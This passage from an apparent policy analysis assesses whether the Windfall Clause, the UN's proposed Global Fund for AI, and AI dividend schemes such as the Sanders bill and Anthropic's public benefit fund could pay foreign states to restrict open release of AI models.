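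The thresholds also rise every year. The IMF projects world output of $158.4 trillion in 2031, which would lift the first threshold to $158 billion. Alphabet would then owe almost nothing on a profit equal to its 2025 profit.

A contract would have to say how to measure world output, because the choice can decide whether a company owes anything. The figures above convert each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. The alternative, purchasing power parity, allows for lower prices in poorer countries and gives $210.3 trillion for 2025. That would put the first threshold at $210 billion, and none of the three companies would owe anything. The drafters suggest using the estimates of a named body such as the World Bank, but a signatory and a distributor would still have to agree on which of that body's series to use.

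### Giving up releases now for money that may come later

A state that agrees to restraint loses the benefits of open release immediately, but the Clause would pay a large amount only if AI later generated extreme profits, those profits went to very few firms, and those firms had signed. If the windfall went to a company that had not signed, or if competition kept every company's profits below 1% of GWP, the state would receive almost nothing in return.

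The delay is part of the design. An earlier paper, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), describes the commitment as *ex ante*, meaning that it should be in force before any firm has a serious prospect of such profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models firms that compete to build transformative AI, where the profits come with a risk of disaster. In this model too, firms give up little expected revenue by joining, because a windfall is unlikely, and the promise starts to influence their decisions only when they believe that transformative AI is plausible. Firms are willing to sign because they will probably never pay much, which makes the promise poor compensation for a state that has to act today.

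The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* also criticises the timing, objecting that the Clause takes effect only after AI has caused extreme concentration of wealth, and it looks instead for ways to spread the gains from the start. A state that had given up open release would have a stronger objection, because by the time the money arrived, one of the closed companies would be among the richest organisations in history and the state would have gone years without an open alternative to that company's models.

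Restraint would also enrich the firms that are supposed to pay for it. Suppose having fewer free rivals let a closed company raise its yearly profit from $160 billion to $180 billion. Its payment would rise by $200 million, shared by the whole world, and the company would keep the other $19.8 billion before tax. Even in the 20% bracket, it would keep 80 cents of each extra dollar. A government could reasonably ask for a separate payment tied to the profits its restraint helped create.

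O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the Clause could be useful before it pays anything, because people who know such a pledge exist may worry less about losing their livelihoods, and because it could help to steady relations between countries. This might help governments facing anxious voters, but it does nothing for a hospital or start-up that needs a model this year and can no longer download one.

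To get around the delay, someone else, such as a development bank, could pay the state in the meantime and collect the windfall later. But the lender would take on the same small chance of repayment, so in practice the payment would be mostly a gift.

### Versions that could pay sooner

The simplest change is to lower the thresholds. If the 1% rate started at 0.01% of GWP, or $12 billion, then Alphabet, Nvidia and Microsoft would together owe about $3.8 billion a year on the profits given above. That is closer to a usable budget, but the firms would be giving up money they already earn, so they would have much less reason to sign. Negotiators could also set the thresholds in absolute profits instead of as shares of GWP, which would make them easier to reach as the world economy grew.

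Another variant would base each firm's obligation on its chance of a windfall when it signs. A firm with a better chance would promise a smaller share, because the same promise costs it more. That may be fair to the firms, but the companies most likely to have a windfall would owe the state the smallest shares.

O'Keefe and colleagues find it especially promising to base payments on a firm's market value. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, so this version could require payments years before those profits arrive, even in a year when the firm made a loss. If the contract treated one-twentieth of a firm's market value as its yearly profit, a company worth $30 trillion would owe about $71 billion even if it had earned nothing. It might not have that much cash, but it could cover the bill by issuing new shares equal to about 0.24% of its existing shares.

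Shares could replace cash entirely. Once a firm passed a set level of profit or market value, it would issue new shares to a non-profit body, which would then receive part of all later profits. The drafters like this partly because it could help a signatory raise money from investors who might otherwise prefer rivals that had not signed. The firm could sell them preferred shares that ranked ahead of the non-profit's. That ranking is a serious weakness for a state, because the firm could keep putting new investors ahead of it. The shares would also carry no votes, to avoid legal problems, so the state would have no say in how the company used or priced its models.

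A contingent convertible bond is a debt that turns into shares if a stated event occurs, in this case windfall profits. It would give the recipients an asset as soon as the pledge was signed. Governments could sell the bond or borrow against it instead of waiting decades for payment, but buyers would pay roughly what the promise was worth to them. On the corrected estimate, that is about $1.08 billion for all the recipients of one firm's pledge, and probably less because the firm might find a way out of it.

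The remaining variants make less difference to a state. The payment rate could rise smoothly instead of in steps, the function could allow for the taxes a firm already pays, or a cap could limit how much each share may earn, like the one OpenAI adopted in 2019.

### How the money would be divided among states

Even a large windfall can influence what governments allow only if it reaches the right ones. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether states should receive equal shares or shares based on population, and whether poorer states should get more money or get it sooner.

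How much each state receives depends heavily on how the money is divided. If the $251 billion that one firm would owe on a profit of 2% of GWP were split equally among the 193 members of the United Nations, each would get about $1.3 billion. That is about $130,000 for each of Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people and less than a dollar for each person in China. If the money were divided by population, China would get about $43 billion, France about $2 billion and Tuvalu about $300,000. If poorer states came first, France and the United States might receive nothing for giving up open release.

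Based on recent profits, Alphabet, Nvidia and Microsoft would together owe roughly $650 million. Dividing this equally would give each state about $3.4 million, and dividing it by population would give France about $5 million. These amounts are probably too small to persuade a government to restrict a company like Mistral.

A payment for restraint needs a different rule, one based on what each state gives up. None of the three proposed distributors has one. The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would have expert managers who make grants wherever they expect the most good per dollar. To guard against corruption, it could limit how much any one nation receives and stop managers from approving grants that mainly benefit their own country. Those safeguards would hinder a scheme that had to send most of its money to a few states that release open models. The managers would also have to show that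 paying a rich government to hold back a model did more good than spending the same money on preventing malaria.

The Windfall Trust would make every living person an equal beneficiary, whether or not their government allowed open release of AI models. A state could raise money from it only by taxing its residents' payments.

The AI for Good Fund would divide its money among teams that use AI to pursue the UN's development goals. Its overseers could create, merge or close teams as needs changed, and the drafters mention that one might work on international stability. Such a team could pay for limits on open release without much change to the rest of the fund. The fund's board might include AI firms as well as governments, development experts and elected representatives, in which case closed laboratories would help decide on payments that hold back their own rivals.

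That conflict of interest might make firms more willing to sign the Clause. In the 2021 model, a firm's reluctance to sign depends partly on how far the funded causes differ from its own values, a quantity called donation enmity. A closed laboratory might object less to paying to reduce the number of open rivals than to paying for malaria nets. A government receiving the money would have reason to ask whether the laboratory was buying safety or market share, and to set its price accordingly.

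## Calculate what the UN's Global Fund for AI would pay, and to whom

Nobody can predict what the Windfall Clause would pay, because the money would come from profits that may never arrive. The Global Fund for AI has a stated size and timetable. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants donors to contribute $3 billion, which the fund would spend within a few years, so a state would avoid the long wait for a windfall. But donors would owe nothing until they chose to give, and as of December 2026 they do not seem to have contributed any money.

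### How the idea became a $3 billion appeal

The High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Guterres convened in 2023, proposed the fund in its final report in September 2024 "to put a floor under the AI divide". The group wanted countries in every region to have enough capacity to understand what AI could do for them, adapt models to local needs and join international projects. It argued that no existing global fund had the size and mandate for this. The UN's own pooled funds struggled to raise money from companies, had little expertise in AI and did not always pay national governments directly.

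In the same month, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. The Compact did not create the fund. According to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks one of the Compact's commitments, governments asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the Advisory Body's idea into account. The request therefore excluded any duty to pay.

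*Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025), which Guterres delivered in July 2025, describes a fund with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, a platform where funders could coordinate, and a service that would match donated computing, training and data with countries that need them. The tracking page lists only one milestone for the commitment, the submission of this report, and marks it "completed".

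In August 2025 the General Assembly acted on other parts of the Advisory Body's programme by setting up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (United Nations, *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms*). Neither gives grants to build capacity.

Governments discussed funding again in December 2025, when they finished a 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital development. The G77, the main coalition of developing countries, wanted stronger commitments on AI capacity and technology transfer. The European Union and others wanted to keep the Compact's approach, and Global Partners Digital (2025) judged that the outcome largely followed their position. Governments agreed on a fellowship for officials and a survey of the UN's existing capacity work, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt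 WSIS+20 outcome document*. They also asked the UN's telecommunications agency to form a task force on financing, which will report in 2027, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*.

Guterres made his appeal at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In the speech, published as the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*, he set the target at $3 billion, the top of his earlier range, and called it less than 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue. That is true of Alphabet, whose 2025 sales were about $400 billion. He also said that the General Assembly had encouraged him. It had asked him for options but had not voted to create a fund.

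### The fund's status in December 2026

The fund appears to have no General Assembly decision establishing it, no administrator, no pledges and no payments. The year's large meetings on AI did not change this.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the summary includes calls for greater investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. CADE mentions no pledge. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

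In September, 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's annual debate raised AI, up from five four years earlier. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America asked mainly for a role in writing the rules. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, objected to poorer countries being "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere".

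The American government will probably not pay into a UN fund for AI, though American companies and foundations could. In February, the United States and Paraguay cast the only two votes against appointing the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

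Governments split again in November, when the Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik counts 42 abstentions in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), and reports that the draft calls for wider access to AI for developing nations and opposes its monopolisation by a few countries and companies. Opponents included the United States, Japan, Norway and Switzerland. The vote is weak evidence about donors, because the draft was not about the fund and several objections concerned procedure.

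Zambia explained its abstention by pointing out that nobody had secured the resources that poorer countries would need to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue. If the UN cannot yet guarantee that its poorest members can attend a meeting, it is a long way from guaranteeing them $3 billion. The fund will also lose its main advocate when Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor may have other priorities.

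### Which countries could apply

Guterres sorts countries into five tiers of AI capacity and matches each tier with the kinds of money it could realistically attract.

| Tier | Typical situation | Likely sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | No national AI strategy, or no plan to carry it out; few specialists; unreliable electricity and internet | Aid, philanthropy, the country's own revenue |
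| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic computing in universities or ministries; trials in health, farming and schools | Aid, philanthropy, the country's own revenue |
| 2, "AI ready" | National data centres of moderate size; start-ups beginning to appear | A mix of philanthropy, development banks and public-private partnerships |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | Wide use of AI in business and public services; access to advanced cloud computing | The same mix, with more private investment |
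| 4, "AI developers" | Firms and institutes that train large models; substantial computing at home | Private shares and loans |

The fund would start with tier 0 countries and add tier 1 countries where appropriate. Private investors seldom lend to either group, because the returns are too low for the risk. Over two to four years, the first $1 billion to $3 billion should move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 and help some of them towards tier 2.

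To reach tier 1, a country needs what Guterres calls a "minimum irreducible" capacity, which consists of basic skills, computing, data and models, along with a national strategy and some part in international cooperation. A government with this capacity could try AI in public services, build data sets in local languages and train officials who can regulate the technology. It would also be more likely to keep its specialists from moving abroad.

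Guterres does not place individual countries in tiers, but he expects most recipients to be least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island states. These categories cover 92 UN members, but they are an imperfect guide to need because they include Singapore, which is rich enough to be a donor. The group could be larger if it were defined by the lack of a national AI strategy. In 2024, 59% of UN members, or about 114 countries, had no such strategy, including 84% of the least developed countries.

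### What each country would get

If the fund raised the full $3 billion and divided it equally, each of the 92 countries would get about $33 million. Equal shares are a reasonable first assumption because Guterres expects the minimum capacity to be similar in size everywhere, at least in the early stages. The table shows the result for other totals and for the shortest and longest periods he suggests.

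| Raised | Per country | Per year over two years | Per year over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10.9 million | $5.4 million | $2.7 million |
| $2 billion | $21.7 million | $10.9 million | $5.4 million |
| $3 billion | $32.6 million | $16.3 million | $8.2 million |

These are upper limits, since the fund would also have to pay for administration, technical reviews and evaluation. If it instead concentrated on 30 countries, each would get $100 million from a $3 billion fund. The other 62 would get nothing unless there were a second round, which nobody has proposed.

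An equal share would come to more than $3,000 per resident in Tuvalu and about 25 cents in Ethiopia. Eight million dollars a year could pay for a national AI centre, a modest computing cluster and training for several hundred officials. It would be far too little to train a leading model, though the fund does not aim to do that.

The same share looks small as compensation for the loss of open models. At the early 2025 price of about $18 a month for moderate use of a leading hosted model, $33 million would pay for one year of access for about 150,000 people, or roughly one Ethiopian in a thousand. Falling prices would let the money cover more people, but the fund would still close after a few years. Guterres wants it to have an exit strategy from the start, whereas a limit on open release would have to last as long as the models were dangerous.

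### How the fund would pay, and whether it could set a release condition

Donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would sit on a steering committee that made the main decisions. Independent panels would judge the technical merit of proposals, and an advisory group would represent smaller donors and civil society. The UN would publish all contributions and decisions.

Most of the money would be ordinary grants, which a country would win by submitting a proposal with goals, activities and a budget. Guterres also suggests performance-based grants, in which the fund pays when a country reaches an agreed target. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria works this way.

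The fund could attach a condition on open release to its performance-based grants, holding back each instalment until the technical panel confirmed that no developer in the country had published a model above the agreed limit. Of the proposals in this field, the UN's fund comes closest to having the staff and procedures for this check, but recipients would almost always pass it.

A release condition would also conflict with the fund's principles that grants follow need and that recipient countries decide what they need. Recipients on the steering committee could fairly object that the condition protected hospitals in other countries while depriving their own countries of a source of free models.

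### Where $3 billion could come from

Governments and foundations would supply most of the money. Guterres also suggests that a group of large technology platforms could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. To raise $3 billion, the group would need $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower. The larger figure is about a quarter of world output in 2025, which was about $118 trillion.

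The target looks easier to reach if contributions are spread over several years. Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had combined sales of about $2 trillion in 2025. If all five gave 0.05% of their sales each year, they would raise $1 billion a year and reach the target in three years. At 0.01%, they would need 15 years.

Guterres does not define which transactions would count. He expects the contribution to be almost imperceptible, which is reasonable for a company that gives 0.05% of its own sales. But suppose a payments company handles $10 trillion a year and keeps 0.3% of it, or $30 billion. A contribution of 0.05% of the value it handles would be $5 billion, a sixth of its revenue, and no such company would volunteer that much.

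Voluntary giving also rewards companies that don't contribute, since they keep their money and would still benefit from the markets the fund opened up. The precedent Guterres cites is a charge on airline tickets for the health agency Unitaid, which passengers had to pay in countries that adopted it. It has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year.

He also suggests donations from cryptocurrency exchanges, loans from development banks alongside the fund's grants, and bonds that would raise money early and be repaid from donors' later payments. Investors wouldn't buy the bonds until donors had made binding pledges covering many years. Such pledges would be worth more to a state than an appeal for donations, because the state could sue, or at least shame, a government that defaulted on a signed pledge.

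Creditors could also cancel a poor country's debt if it spent an equivalent amount on AI. A government that owed $50 million would still spend $50 million, but at home, on computing and training it might not otherwise have chosen. The swap would help a country short of foreign currency, but as payment for giving something up, it would be worth much less than $50 million in cash.

The best evidence of what donors will give to the UN for digital projects is the Digital Cooperation Fund, which dates from 2023. The fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) puts total commitments at $8.6 million as of March 2026, from nine governments and three philanthropic organisations. The largest single commitment is $2 million. The donors do not include any technology company, the United States, China, France or the United Kingdom. The $3 billion target is about 350 times the total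 committed to the Digital Cooperation Fund. Divided equally among the 92 countries, $8.6 million would give each about $93,000.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the Global Fund for AI. The Digital Cooperation Fund pays for coordination, conferences and technical standards, and it has asked for sums such as $4 million for one programme. Donors with little interest in that work might pay more for computers and training in poor countries. Still, the existing fund shows that the UN would have to attract a different class of donor, and so far none has come forward.

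### Other money for AI capacity

The UN's appeal competes with several larger announcements. In early 2025 the Global AI Summit on Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund for the continent, and the European Union launched €200 billion of investment in AI and related projects, mostly for its own members. Guterres warns that several announcements had no identified source of money. Even if the African fund materialised and covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing from recent announcements.

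The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have got further with a smaller scheme. They are starting their AI 10 Billion Initiative in five countries and aim to mobilise $1 billion a year, according to Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*. Development banks usually count loans and private investment, as well as grants, as money they "mobilise", so headline totals are a poor guide to what a government would gain. A country that borrows $100 million at a low rate has to repay it, so it gains only the interest it saves and access to money that private lenders would have refused.

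These schemes would also weaken the UN's bargaining position if it ever made its funding conditional on how states release models. A government that disliked the condition could apply to another fund, and none of the other funders has an evident reason to insist on restraint in publishing models.

### The states that publish strong models would receive nothing

China, France and the United States all fit tier 4, which covers countries whose firms train large models. Guterres writes that such countries "may not need foundational support" and expects them to raise money from private investors. The fund was therefore not meant to pay the states whose restraint would matter most.

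Redirecting the money would not help much. If the fund split its entire $3 billion equally among those three governments over four years, each would get $250 million a year, which China's economy produces in less than ten minutes. The poorest countries would lose all their grants from the fund, and donors who had given for farming and health projects could reasonably ask for their money back.

The fund also leaves out countries that might publish strong models later. Tier 2 and tier 3 countries would get coordination help and donated services, but few or no grants. Some of them already have national computing centres and good universities, and could start publishing strong models within a few years. Guterres's plan encourages this, since its path to tier 4 calls for investment in advanced hardware and the ability to train large models. The fund's recipients start from tier 0 and are much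 further from publishing such models.

### A release limit would remove something the fund relies on

The countries the fund does intend to help depend on other people's models. Guterres notes that training a model from scratch is slow and expensive and that proprietary models often carry substantial licence fees. Open source and shared models let people in poor countries adapt an existing system instead. Reusing models that others have trained is one of the four capacities a country must develop to reach tier 1, along with computing, data and skills.

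A UN fund that paid governments to stop open releases would also work against other parts of the UN's work. Guterres hopes that tier 4 countries will contribute through open research. The December 2025 review, which governments adopted by consensus, highlighted the need to share open models and data, according to a summary by RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states. The Digital Cooperation Fund has a programme for open-source software, though it deals with software in general and has done little on model weights so far.

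How much the recipients would lose depends on how negotiators defined the limit. Many of a tier 0 country's first uses, such as diagnosing crop disease or translating health advice, probably need only small models well below any plausible limit. But these countries could also run larger models despite their poor infrastructure. Meta's Muse Spark Open needs only two desktop computers, which a ministry or university in almost any country could buy.

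A fixed ceiling on capability would put the recipients at a greater disadvantage each year. In the first year a health ministry would lose only the newest models, but by the fourth it would be adapting systems several generations old while richer countries paid for the latest closed ones. With a twelve-month delay, the ministry would always be about a year behind, which could be tolerable in a programme lasting two to four years.

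Closed-model companies could fill part of the gap through the matching service in Guterres's plan. He suggests that companies might provide services at cost or below market rates in exchange for access to new markets and skilled workers. A company could offer a country free use of its hosted models for a few years. The country would get better models than any it could download, but the company could start charging once ministries had built their systems around the models. This would undermine countries' interest in technological autonomy, which Guterres asks planners to take into account.

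The fund might compensate states that rely on open models as part of a larger agreement, with separate money for the states that publish them. The 92 vulnerable countries could offer their votes in return. They make up nearly half of the UN's 193 members, and the Russian draft in November passed with only 79 votes. If governments negotiated a limit on open release through the General Assembly, a group of that size could decide whether it won a majority. The resolution would not bind China or the United States, so the votes would give the limit legitimacy but no means of enforcement.

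A finance ministry in one of these countries should ask whether the offer contains any new money. Guterres has already proposed giving tier 0 countries these grants without asking for anything in return. If donors revived the same $3 billion with a release limit attached, the country would be giving up future open models for aid that the UN had already sought for it.

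## Check whether an AI dividend would reach foreign states

The Global Fund for AI depends on donors who may give nothing. A tax on AI companies, or a public shareholding in them, could raise much more money every year without appealing to donors. Politicians and companies proposed several such schemes in 2026. Each year, the largest would pay out over a hundred times the UN's $3 billion target, but almost all of the money would go to people in the country that collects it.

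### Taxes, shares and gifts

Most of the tax proposals come from the United States. Infostart's *AI- és robotadót szorgalmaznak* (2026) describes several of them. Senator Elizabeth Warren would tax the energy and water that data centres use. Senator Mark Kelly would tax digital advertising, the use of data and the excess profits of AI companies. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a "token tax" that would give the government about 3% of the revenue from each use of a model. A company with $50 billion in annual sales would owe about $1.5 billion a year, whether or not it made a profit.

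A government can also collect a tax in shares, put them in a public wealth fund and pay out part of the returns, so the public would gain if the companies grew. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, call a tax the best way to secure the public's place as a co-owner of AI.

Some companies and their owners have offered shares voluntarily. In October 2026 Elon Musk said he intended to give "every kid in America" one share in SpaceX, his space and AI company, according to Mint's *Safety net cue*. Anthropic made a much larger commitment the same month.

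### The Sanders bill

The most detailed scheme is a bill by Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont. According to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026), companies with AI sales of at least $200 million a year would make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Companies that reached the threshold later would do the same when they reached it.

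The bill's definition of an AI business includes data centres and computing infrastructure, according to Thomson Reuters, so the tax would reach suppliers as well as the laboratories that train models. Broadband Breakfast reports that a company with other businesses would give up a stake only in its AI business. That limit would be hard to apply to a company like Alphabet, whose search engine now relies heavily on AI.

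Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion, which implies the companies are worth $14 trillion in total. Paying out 5% a year would cost $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans.

The source of the cash is less clear. Fortune (2026) describes the 5% as a dividend that the AI companies would be expected to pay. But large technology companies usually pay shareholders about 1% of their market value a year or less, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent more than they earned in 2025, so the fund would probably have to sell shares to make up the difference. If it sold 5% of its shares every year and prices stayed flat, it would be 40% smaller after ten years. Sanders says the public would lose nothing if AI share prices collapsed, because it would not have bought the shares. But if prices halved, a 5% payout would fall to about $500 per person.

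Roll Call (2026) judged in June that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The idea behind it has wider support, since President Trump has also spoken favourably of a public stake in AI companies.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have offered

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The proposal appears in a 13-page policy paper, which OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents as a set of ideas for sharing prosperity. The Next Web covered the paper in April in *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

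OpenAI left open who would supply the fund's first assets. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* cites an earlier proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to tax companies above a certain size at 2.5% of their value each year, payable in shares. The tax would raise $350 billion a year, the same as Sanders's payout, if it applied to the $14 trillion of companies that the Sanders bill implies. The public would own about 22% of the companies after ten years, compared with 50% at once under the Sanders bill.

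OpenAI also talked with the Trump administration about donating 1% to 5% of its equity, according to *OpenAI Proposes Public Wealth Fund to Share AI Profits with Americans* (Miller, 2026), an article on an investment site. For a company worth $1 trillion, this one-time gift would be worth $10 billion to $50 billion, or $29 to $147 per American.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI because its fund already exists. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. The fund received nearly 850 million shares, worth about $80 billion at $95 each, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. If the board added the full 2% at the next threshold, a share price of about $124.50, the fund would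 hold roughly $148 billion of shares.

Under the windfall function, Anthropic would owe nothing until its yearly profit passed about $120 billion. Its own fund puts money aside much earlier, and the fund can sell its shares even in a year when the company makes a loss. But Anthropic has not said when it will distribute the money or who will be eligible, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*.

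### Who would be paid

The proposals that specify recipients would pay people at home. AP reports that the Sanders bill would pay "every American", while Roll Call says "taxpayers". The difference could affect children and people with no income. OpenAI refers to citizens, and Miller to all US residents, who include more than 20 million noncitizens. Byrne (2026), a British member of Parliament, calls for a National AI Dividend Fund in Britain in *A Piece of the Machine*. Most of the American tax proposals would help displaced workers through income support, retraining or public jobs.

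The usual model for an AI dividend is Alaska, which invests oil revenue in a public fund and pays its residents a yearly dividend. The fund has over $89 billion and paid each Alaskan $1,000 in 2025, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. Non-residents receive nothing, although drivers elsewhere bought much of the oil. An American AI dividend would likewise go only to Americans, even though subscribers in Kenya or France would help make the companies valuable.

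Sanders's argument for the tax would justify a much wider group of recipients. He says that AI is "built on the collective knowledge of humanity" and that its wealth must therefore benefit humanity, as Thomson Reuters reports. Americans are about 4% of humanity. Few senators would vote to split the fund's $350 billion equally among everyone in the world, since each person would get about $43 a year, and an American family of four would get about $170 instead of $4,100.

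Some proposals would send payments across borders, but they lack a comparable source of money. Dennis and colleagues list several ways to share AI profits internationally, but warn that leading states may resist when sharing conflicts with their strategic goals. The Windfall Trust, one of the distributors proposed for the Windfall Clause, would pay every living person, but only from profits that no signatory has yet earned.

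Anthropic's fund is the main possible exception. The company says it might make "direct distributions to specific populations", which could include people outside the United States. Its leading example is workers who lose out because of AI, who live in every country. But Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad, and paying a foreign government to pass a law restricting open models comes close to that.

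### What a tenth of the dividend would pay

If Congress passed the Sanders bill and reserved 10% of the yearly payout for foreign states that gave up open release, those states would receive $35 billion a year, and each American's payment would fall from about $1,030 to $927. Ten states splitting the money equally would get $3.5 billion each, more than the UN wants for its entire fund, and a hundred states would get $350 million each.

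The table applies the same calculation to Anthropic's fund, assuming it also paid out 5% a year, or $4 billion, and sent a tenth of that abroad. It shows the four countries outside the United States where Dennis and colleagues found companies pursuing the most advanced AI in early 2025.

| Equal shares, per year | Sanders fund, 10 states | Sanders fund, 100 states | Anthropic fund, 10 states | Anthropic fund, 100 states |
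|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state | $3.5 billion | $350 million | $40 million | $4 million |
| Per person in China | $2.50 | $0.25 | $0.03 | Under $0.01 |
| Per person in France | $51 | $5.10 | $0.59 | $0.06 |
| Per person in Canada | $85 | $8.50 | $0.98 | $0.10 |
| Per person in the UAE | $320 | $32 | $3.60 | $0.36 |

Dividing the money by population would favour the largest countries. If the ten states were China, India, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, South Korea, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and Switzerland, which together have about 3.3 billion people, the $35 billion would come to about $10.50 per person. India and China would each receive about $15 billion and France about $700 million. If the money went to the hundred most populous states other than the United States, it would come to about $4.50 per person, and China would receive $6.4 billion and France about $300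 million.

Under equal shares, adding ninety states that cannot publish a strong model would cut the payment to China by nine-tenths and prevent almost no releases. Excluding them would reserve the money for states that can publish one, but countries that only use open models would get nothing.

All these figures depend on the 5% payout. If the fund paid out 1% a year, which is closer to what technology companies distribute, each of the ten states would get $700 million under equal shares.

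Americans might recover some of the cost through the fund, since it would own half of the companies that compete with free models. If foreign restraint raised the fund's value by about 11%, paying a tenth abroad would leave the domestic dividend unchanged, because 90% of 111 is about 100. An increase that large seems doubtful. Mozilla estimates that open models earn only 4% of AI revenue. To gain that much, closed companies would have to turn many free users into paying ones.

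### Why one state's dividend is hard to promise to another

An American president could offer the $35 billion in a negotiation, but the Constitution allows the government to spend money only after Congress has appropriated it. Even a treaty that two-thirds of the Senate has approved normally needs a separate law to fund its payments. Congress could avoid a yearly vote by passing a permanent appropriation, but a later Congress could repeal it.

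Alaska's dividend can change a lot even though its recipients are voters. The state's legislature sets the amount each year, and it fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Most of the money the state now takes from the fund each year pays for public services. A foreign government receiving an AI dividend could not vote against legislators who cut it.

Domestic claims on the money would also grow as AI spread. Infostart notes that nearly two-thirds of tax revenue comes from taxes and contributions on wages. Suppose a government collects $3 trillion a year, $2 trillion of it from wages, and AI then eliminates a tenth of that wage revenue. An AI tax that raised $200 billion would only replace the lost revenue, while more people needed help. Bill Gates argues similarly for taxing robots, warning that pension systems will otherwise head for bankruptcy. A finance minister would then find it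 hard to defend sending a tenth of the new tax abroad.

Supporters of a foreign payment could reply that Americans would be paying for fewer attacks on their own hospitals, just as they pay for defence. Under the Sanders bill, the president would nominate the seven members of the fund's commission, whose job would be to block company decisions that hurt Americans and support policies that help them. Commissioners could argue that foreign restraint fits this purpose.

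The fund would own half of Amazon's AI business and half of Meta's, so its commissioners could vote against publishing a dangerous model. This would limit American releases more cheaply than payments would. Congress would therefore need to pay only for restraint abroad, and most of that money would go to China. A candidate could easily campaign against these payments, and foreign governments would consider that when deciding whether to trust the promise. They would also know that the United States closed its main foreign aid agency in 2025 after a change of president.

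### Shares in an international trust

A trust could avoid these yearly decisions. Congress would vote once to transfer some of the fund's shares to a trust outside its control, and the trustees would pay the recipient states from dividends and share sales. They would withhold a state's payment if one of its developers published a model above the limit. To stop the payments, a later Congress would have to take back property that the trust already owned, which is legally and politically harder than removing an item from a budget.

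The first vote in Congress would be difficult to win because legislators would have to give up $700 billion of shares at the start, a tenth of the Sanders fund and 20 times a single yearly payment. The trust would need that much to pay $35 billion a year at a 5% payout. Legislators would probably also refuse to let China or other foreign governments vote in American AI companies, so the trust would need non-voting shares.

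A trust would also depend on the country where its companies are based. The United States normally withholds 30% of dividends paid to foreign shareholders, but it generally exempts foreign governments. If Congress withdrew that exemption for the trust and all its income came from dividends, the $35 billion would fall to $24.5 billion. Congress could also freeze the shares, much as Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves in 2022. Holding the shares in Switzerland would not help much, because the American companies would still keep the share register and pay the dividends.

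Some recipients could buy similar assets themselves. China and the United Arab Emirates already have sovereign wealth funds, as Fortune notes, and Anthropic's shares are now on sale to the public. A trust would give those governments more money but not access to a new kind of investment. It would be more useful to a poor country with no savings to invest.

Negotiators could reduce the risk on both sides by transferring ownership gradually. Suppose the trust set aside $70 billion of shares for each of ten states and handed over a tenth after each year of restraint. If Congress ended the scheme after three years, a state would keep shares worth $21 billion at the original price and could let its developers publish again. If the state broke the agreement in the fourth year, it would lose the remaining $49 billion. Each state would receive $7 billion of shares a year, twice the $3.5 billion in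 the earlier example, because it would be acquiring the assets as well as their income. The payments would end after ten years, so the payers would need a new agreement if the models they wanted to keep private were still dangerous.

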